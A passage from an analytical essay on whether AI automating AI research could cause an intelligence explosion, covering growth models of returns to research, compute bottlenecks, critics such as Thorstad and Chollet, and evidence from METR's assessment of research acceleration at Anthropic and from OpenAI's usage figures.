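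While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. A better chatbot doesn't create more computer scientists, so if companies stopped hiring, progress would slow. If AI does all the research, *R* grows with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With *R* proportional to *S*, the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *S*^(λ − β).

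Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. They call *r* the returns to research, and it measures how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When *r* is 1.3, doubling the effort doubles quality 1.3 times, which is more than enough to double the effort again. When *r* is 0.7, quality doubles only 0.7 times, and progress slows.

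Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If *r* = 1.3, each doubling is 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as fast as the one before, and if *r* = 0.7, each takes about 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research | First four doublings (months) | Time until software is 1,000 times better | Time until it is a million times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.3 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 | 28 months | 31 months |
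| *r* = 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | 10 years |
| *r* = 0.7 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 | 15 years | 136 years |

In the first case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would take only 6/(1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 32 months. The formula thus predicts infinitely good software in under three years, which is absurd. The 101st doubling would last about 15 thousandths of a second, and nobody could design an improvement, train a system with it and test the result in that time. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a leading training run can take three months or more, that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. An *r* above 1 today means that progress would accelerate for a while, but we can't use the formula to work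 out how long.

People have taken such a curve too literally before. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes a 1960 model that fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population growth rate has instead been falling since the 1960s.

The model also implies that Good was wrong about when acceleration would start. He began with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but the equation has no threshold at that level. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplifying progress begins when each gain in research ability raises future productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. Cheap and numerous AI might pass that point while still somewhat worse than the best researchers, and even AI far better than them might not reach it if good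 ideas ran out quickly enough.

### What past research suggests about *r*

Fully automated research doesn't exist yet, so economists estimate *r* from human research. They count how many times software quality doubled over some period and divide by how many times research effort doubled. If quality doubled four times while effort doubled three times, *r* was about 1.3.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. Some of the best data came from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep detailed records of the changes they test. The estimate for Stockfish was about 0.8. Estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error.

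Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought reviewed the evidence in 2025 and concluded that *r* could well be above 1. In a later model, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2.

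*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a cruder calculation for the whole field. It assumes that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. Research effort, including staff and chips, has also roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* about 1. But the paper also cites a newer estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1.

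Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what would follow from the higher estimates. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. About 17 months after full automation, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, with a year's worth of today's progress made in about five weeks. This assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

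The data are too weak to support firm conclusions. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which leaves out anyone who works in a neighbouring field or for a company that keeps its methods secret. Compute also grew rapidly during the years they studied. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers have a lot of compute, so crediting all such gains to researchers makes *r* too high. Other omissions make *r* too low, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, and counting researchers can't capture the advantage of one brilliant researcher over many mediocre ones.

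These errors matter more than they would if the estimates were all near 3 or all near 0.2, because the estimates fall on both sides of 1, where the model switches from predicting that progress will slow down to predicting that it will speed up. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to show either that an explosion will happen or that it can't.

### Do good ideas run out too fast?

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that replacing the people with machines wouldn't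 help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

This is true, but the growth model already includes it. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the question is whether the number of researchers grows faster. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, although research productivity fell 18-fold. That is about 21 doublings of the product for just over four doublings of effort, so *r* was about 5, far above the threshold. The returns to labour alone would be lower, since the effort included money for equipment as well as people. Still, falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration.

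Thorstad makes a better point about how long high returns would last. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observed that Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was but unable to design a computer. Estimates of *r* have a similar weakness, because they describe the past decade or so, and an explosion would need high returns to continue while software improved thousands or millions of times over.

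His examples of physical limits apply mainly to hardware. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them. Software can improve without smaller transistors. Children learn from far less text than language models need, which suggests that software could still get much better.

The claim Thorstad disputes, like Chalmers's AI++, also goes further than the conclusion about this century requires. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building a system far better than the best chemists and diplomats might take only a few such jumps.

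### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the case of science

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different argument in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He thought that most human ability comes from a person's surroundings, such as language, books, tools and colleagues, and that a brain cut off from them could achieve little. A cleverer machine would therefore soon be limited by its own surroundings. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since scientists use computers and instruments that earlier science made possible. Yet in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the resources devoted to science have grown exponentially.

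Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had written about self-improving AI since around 2000, replied that Chollet underestimated how much brains matter. He pointed out that chimpanzees don't build a civilisation, and that people had to build theirs before it could help them. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded at Go without learning from human games.

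AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the claim that ability must come from a culture, but weaker evidence against the claim about surroundings in general, because a Go program, unlike a chemist, can generate all the experience it needs. The history of science is a poor guide to *r* in automated research. Discoveries gave scientists better instruments, but scientists had much the same brains in 2000 as in 1700, and training another one still took decades. If AI did the research, each discovery could improve the researchers as well.

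### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI researchers also depend on their surroundings, as Chollet's argument would predict. They test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

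Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose that labour *L* and compute *K* both start at 1 and matter equally at first. Total research effort is then

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Now let labour grow 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
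| σ = 2 | 266-fold |
| σ = 1 (the limit of the formula) | 32-fold |
| σ = 0.5 | just under twofold |

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips raises research effort only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, for example, a trillion researchers would do barely better than a thousand.

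Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in the simpler version of their model, but complements in a version that accounts for the size of the leading models. The second version assumes that only experiments near that size are informative, so a given stock of chips can run fewer informative experiments as the leading models grow.

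More efficient software may not let a company run more experiments, according to Chan and colleagues. It reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but also the compute needed to train a leading model, so developers train larger ones. If experiments have to grow at the same rate as those models, the company can run no more of them than before. In that case, Chan and colleagues think, based on the limited data available, that a software-driven explosion would be impossible.

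Ho and Whitfill find that accounting for compute cuts the returns to research by about two-thirds, to below 1. This could happen if researchers' work makes up only a third of research effort, because doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would then bring only about a third of the gain from doubling everything. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model.

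AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips in several ways. In some cases, they can already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better predictions would reduce the need for large experiments. Good researchers choose more informative experiments, so more capable AI might learn more from each one. Some ideas can also be checked by reasoning alone. Nobody knows how much these methods would make up for the shortage, and we are unlikely to find out by further analysing the same ten years of data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

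### Work that AI can't do

People may also remain necessary for part of the research. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. That limit would rise to a hundred times if people were needed for only a hundredth of the process.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates greater efficiency, which gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The simple model combines both in *S*. If every task is essential, efficiency alone soon stops helping, just as hiring more cooks doesn't help a restaurant that has one waiter. An explosion would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Meeting the paper's conditions would still not be enough for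 an explosion, because the paper leaves out the compute used for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress to produce temporary "growth spurts". AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up the programs that run on chips. If such a program already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its full efficiency, improving the program can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process no longer needs any compute. Someone who measured progress shortly before a spurt ended might wrongly conclude that an explosion had begun.

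### Can a machine leave the framework it was built in?

Klainerman thinks the most important part of research is the work people would still have to do. He distinguishes several achievements that are all called self-improvement. The simplest is AlphaZero's progress at chess. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding agent, rewrites its own software and tests the changes on programming problems, and some of the changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. In his view, none of these comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, because each system pursues an objective that people supplied. He argues that optimisation finds the best point within a framework, whereas the great advances in science replaced the framework, as general relativity did with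 Newtonian mechanics.

There is probably no such gradient, meaning no series of small improvements that leads from Newton's theory to Einstein's. But a researcher can compare two frameworks without a gradient if some test applies to both. Before 2017 most translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The inventors of the transformer dropped that design, trained their own model for three and a half days on eight chips, and found that it translated better. AI research has many tests of this kind, which makes it more promising than physics for a machine that proposes radical designs and keeps the ones that work. Proposing a design worth testing is the difficult part. Machines have shown less sign of that ability than of skill at solving stated problems, and Klainerman expects major new ideas in AI to come from people for the foreseeable future.

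If he is right, AI would speed up the work between big ideas, and people would set the long-run pace. That would rule out a sustained explosion but not progress. People invented the transformer and the reasoning models without help from such AI, and they could presumably have more such ideas before 2110.

Current experiments in self-improvement give him some support. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the gains in most of them level off quickly. Having a model criticise and revise its own answers stops helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests that people wrote. Models that train on the unfiltered output of earlier models can also deteriorate from one generation to the next.

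The paper connects these failures with an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s he suggested that machines below some critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build more complex ones, a process that might become "explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that a system needs an adequate description of its own workings to pass such a threshold, and they see no evidence that today's models have one. But the loop in step four doesn't require a machine to understand itself. Human researchers improve AI without a description of their own brains, and a team of AI systems could work on its successor in the same way, by running experiments and reading the results. The team would need reliable outside tests, which are often available in AI research.

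### Fast AI research and slow data

AI that became superhuman at AI research would not automatically become superhuman at everything else. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test a change to a training program and learn from the result, whereas advances in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Text from the internet won't make up for this, because they expect the supply to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful training examples for AI that is already better than they are.

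Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. A company might have software that redesigns itself every week but still negotiates worse than an experienced diplomat. Success in easily checked work might eventually spread to other work, as skills in mathematics have to some extent, but nothing in the model guarantees this. An explosion in AI research would therefore not necessarily produce superintelligence.

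### A one-off speed-up, steady faster progress or an explosion

Predicting that AI will speed up AI research is different from predicting an intelligence explosion, though people often treat the two as the same. The word "explosion" also causes confusion because researchers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which nobody should expect, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress made in months or less. Three different outcomes are possible.

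The mildest form of acceleration is a one-off speed-up. Suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large, after which effort grows at its old rate. With *r* = 1.3, software eventually becomes 10^1.3 ≈ 20 times better than it would otherwise have been at the same date. If software quality had been doubling every six months, the field ends up about two years ahead of schedule and then continues at the old pace.

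Progress can stay faster even when *r* is below 1, as long as companies keep adding chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so the research workforce grows with both the number of chips and the quality of the software. With *r* = 0.7, software quality then doubles *r*/(1 − *r*) ≈ 2.3 times for each doubling of the chips. If better software didn't add to the workforce, it would double only 0.7 times. The feedback therefore makes progress more than three times as fast, though it is too weak to sustain itself without more chips. Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle produce acceleration by itself, though they expect it to work more slowly.

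An explosion requires feedback strong enough to sustain itself without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition in a form that companies could check before research is fully automated. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If doubling research effort doubles efficiency, as in their rough calculation, the process sustains itself when those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, compared with their very rough estimate of 9 per cent today.

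Superintelligence before 2110 doesn't depend on reaching that threshold. Suppose AI takes over all AI research only in 2050, the first doubling takes six months, the number of chips stays fixed, and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but about 16 would still fit in by 2110, making software roughly 70,000 times as efficient. If a shortage of compute for experiments cut *r* to 0.35, there would be about nine doublings, making software nearly 700 times as efficient. Developers achieved about the same gain between 2019 and 2026, when the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700.

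Software that is 700 times as efficient isn't 700 times as intelligent, and nobody can say how many doublings separate today's systems from superintelligence. But in both calculations the process is fizzling out, and the assumption that nobody adds a chip for 60 years is far too pessimistic. An explosion would matter enormously in the few years after AI takes over the research, but over 60 years slower progress has time to add up.

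## Step four in practice: is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now give much of their research work to their own models, so people can measure part of what step four predicts. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, some of its staff say they work twelve times as fast, and its models improve about twice as fast. These published figures measure different things, so they could all be true even though they look inconsistent.

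### Eight times the code is not eight times the research

Step four is about how much better a company's models become in a year, and code is only an input to that. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of that code. The company called the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

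Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much writing eight times as much code might raise a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI doesn't speed up the other half, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 in the simplest economic model. The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than the model assumes.

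This figure of 2.8 is a labour uplift, the number of times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the term strictly. An uplift of four means that AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that research speed is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, if compute stays the same, the 2.8-fold labour uplift from eight times as much code makes research only about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8).

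Even 2.8 may be too high, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job and people now ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but adds that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic has also tested its models on research tasks. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, agents investigated how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and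 wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, which favoured the models, so the improvement over five months is more informative than either score.

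### People misjudge their own speed

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. AI made the developers about 20 per cent slower, although they thought afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the tools date from early 2025 and many of the developers had little practice with them. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because someone who watches a program write code may feel that the work is going quickly and forget the time spent waiting for the code and correcting it.

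METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it did not produce a reliable figure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not properly measure time per task when developers ran several agents at once. Kwa takes the refusals as a sign that AI now helps a great deal. That is plausible, but the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them.

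Survey respondents have continued to report large gains from AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that they had produced 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025, around the time METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. They had different jobs from the developers in the trial, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution.

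In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic expects that this estimate is somewhat too high. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

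### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They looked at test results for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

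METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to notes on Epoch AI. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

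| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. Including the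 unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and says that other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Yet METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told it of "signs of life" there. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

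Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80 per cent figure is therefore a judgement by people who have seen the data and are still unsure how to interpret it.

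METR has reasons to be careful, but also reasons to be lenient. It disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

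The result differed from what some of those involved had been saying, though. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

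A more basic limitation is that the index covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. And the best models already score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's tests, so their scores have little room to rise.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who made the estimate of evolution's computation and now works at METR, took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace requires researchers to be working far more than twice as fast. The calculation has three steps:

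1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration, so they must arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if methods used to supply two-thirds of all progress, then ⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
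2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute stays on its old trend, research speeds up only by the square root of the labour uplift. The uplift therefore has to be between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. After several months of this, Cotra suggests, it may need to be about 10.

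Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 12 from the latest internal model, which seems to match the calculation. But they reported it through emoji reactions in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. After the 2025 trial, the staff's impression that they are working much faster does little to confirm the calculation.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the starting pace, because the second step squares any error. The next table applies the first two steps to other figures in METR's range. It assumes that better methods previously supplied two-thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

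| Overall pace | Pace of better methods | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

If the estimate that includes all developers is right, the uplift need only be about 2.6, close to what Kwa inferred from the volume of code. METR's data are consistent with both that figure and one several times as large.

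### How much of it was extra compute?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because each chip then tests better ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the compute for experiments relative to its old trend would by itself multiply the overall pace by 1.24. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that if this compute rose in proportion to the uplift, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration.

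This is the strongest of his objections. In Cotra's second step, labour and compute for experiments together have to make up a factor of about 6.3. If Anthropic doubled the compute, a labour uplift of 3.1 would be enough. The objection also matters for the theory, because a company that moves half its chips to research can't repeat that every year, and after that the feedback can go no faster than the company can buy chips. AI would still be part of the cause if it was why Anthropic bought extra chips or moved them from other work, which may well be the case. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing how much compute its experiments used before and after October 2025.

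Tadepalli also tries to show that the uplifts people quote are implausible. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, he calculates, the company would rather lose 98 per cent of them, or 91 per cent of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models. The first figure assumes that working seven times as fast is as valuable as having 49 (7²) times as many people, since 1/49 is about 2 per cent. The second comes from Greenblatt's formula. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

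They probably would, but the formula is least reliable at such extremes. A company that kept only 2 per cent of its researchers would lose most of its knowledge of how its own systems work, and no increase in speed would replace that. So someone could refuse the trade and still be right to report a large uplift.

OpenAI has asked its researchers a more realistic version of the question. The typical respondent would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace by only 10 to 12 per cent. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

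This question is better than asking people how much faster they feel, because it makes them weigh AI against something else of value. But it compares the best current AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 2. The answers are therefore more useful as evidence of what changed during 2026, and a change of 1.3 times is well below what Cotra's argument requires. They also come from a different company, and Anthropic may have gained more.

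Tadepalli's last piece of evidence about the speed-up is that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in autumn 2026. If better internal models were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a tenfold uplift, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. This is suggestive, but DeepMind has a lot of chips, and catching up is often easier than leading because others have already shown what works.

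An uplift of two to four times fits most of this evidence better than one of ten times. Even the smaller uplift would mean that AI has measurably sped up AI research, which nobody could have shown two years ago. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because of METR's assessment, but Tadepalli points out that it concerns only AI research. It leaves open whether faster AI research would produce machines that surpass people at everything else.

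### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI reports much the same pattern of heavy use and uncertain effect. It says that by mid-August 2026 its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day. A day of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than a day of a person's work, so these figures show how much researchers rely on agents but don't measure how much faster researchers make discoveries.

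The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal, so the increase may be due as much to the added chips as to AI agents. Chips also seem to be in short supply. When OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its most advanced model, Astra, that month, the compute used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

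Agents have replaced some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. But high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what agents write. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. That is consistent with the success rates in its November report, which were still below half for an afternoon's work.

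Counts of workdays, spending and experiments measure activity, not results. One measure of results is pretraining loss, the error a language model makes when it predicts text it has not trained on. It does not depend on tests of ability or on how a capability index was built. If a company's loss began to fall several times faster than before, without faster growth in training compute, that would be evidence of faster progress.

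It would not mean that the models' abilities were improving several times as fast, because a small drop in loss can greatly improve some abilities and leave others unchanged. It also would not show how much of the work AI did, because the loss falls in the same way whether an AI or a human researcher found the better design.

### Telling a passing speed-up from one that feeds on itself

Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, whose training methods were invented by people. A single invention can speed up progress for a year or two while developers exploit it, and the first year looks just like the start of an intelligence explosion on a graph.

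If a company's pace doubled, the following years would show whether the gain was a one-off. A one-off gain would leave the pace at double or let it sink back, whereas feedback strong enough for an explosion would raise it to three times the old pace and then five, with no faster growth in chips. Cotra's third step provides an earlier warning. Because ideas get harder to find, the pace should soon fall if the help from AI stops growing. A company that holds a doubled pace for several years without adding chips any faster must therefore be getting more and more help from AI, although that would still not be an explosion. An explosion would require each gain in capability to raise research productivity by considerably more than Cunningham and colleagues estimate it does today.

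The trend in compute for experiments matters just as much. If progress speeds up only when a company gives its researchers more chips, then its budget and the supply of chips are limiting progress. If researchers learn more each year from the same number of chips, AI may be choosing better experiments or replacing some experiments with reasoning.

Which work the agents take over also matters. Anthropic says progress could stall if adding compute and data doesn't give AI the judgement of a great researcher. The company thinks this is unlikely, since every ability it can measure has kept improving. One sign that it is right would be agents regularly choosing experiments that lead to better models. If agents write more and more code but people still choose nearly all the experiments, human judgement will limit how fast research moves.

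Companies could also measure directly how much AI speeds up their research. METR's second trial failed because volunteers would not work without AI, but an employer can decide which tools its staff use. It could give randomly chosen research teams a model from a year earlier for two months, keep every team's compute the same, and compare how much those teams and the others improved the next model. Repeating the trial every year would show whether the newest model's advantage over its predecessor was growing or shrinking.

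## When: forecasts, their record and what could prevent it

Few researchers have asked experts directly whether superintelligence will exist by 2110. Most have asked when machines will beat people at every task, and smaller groups of forecasters publish dates for particular milestones along the way. Nearly all these dates are no later than 2110, but one prominent survey result is 2116.

### What AI researchers have predicted since 2016

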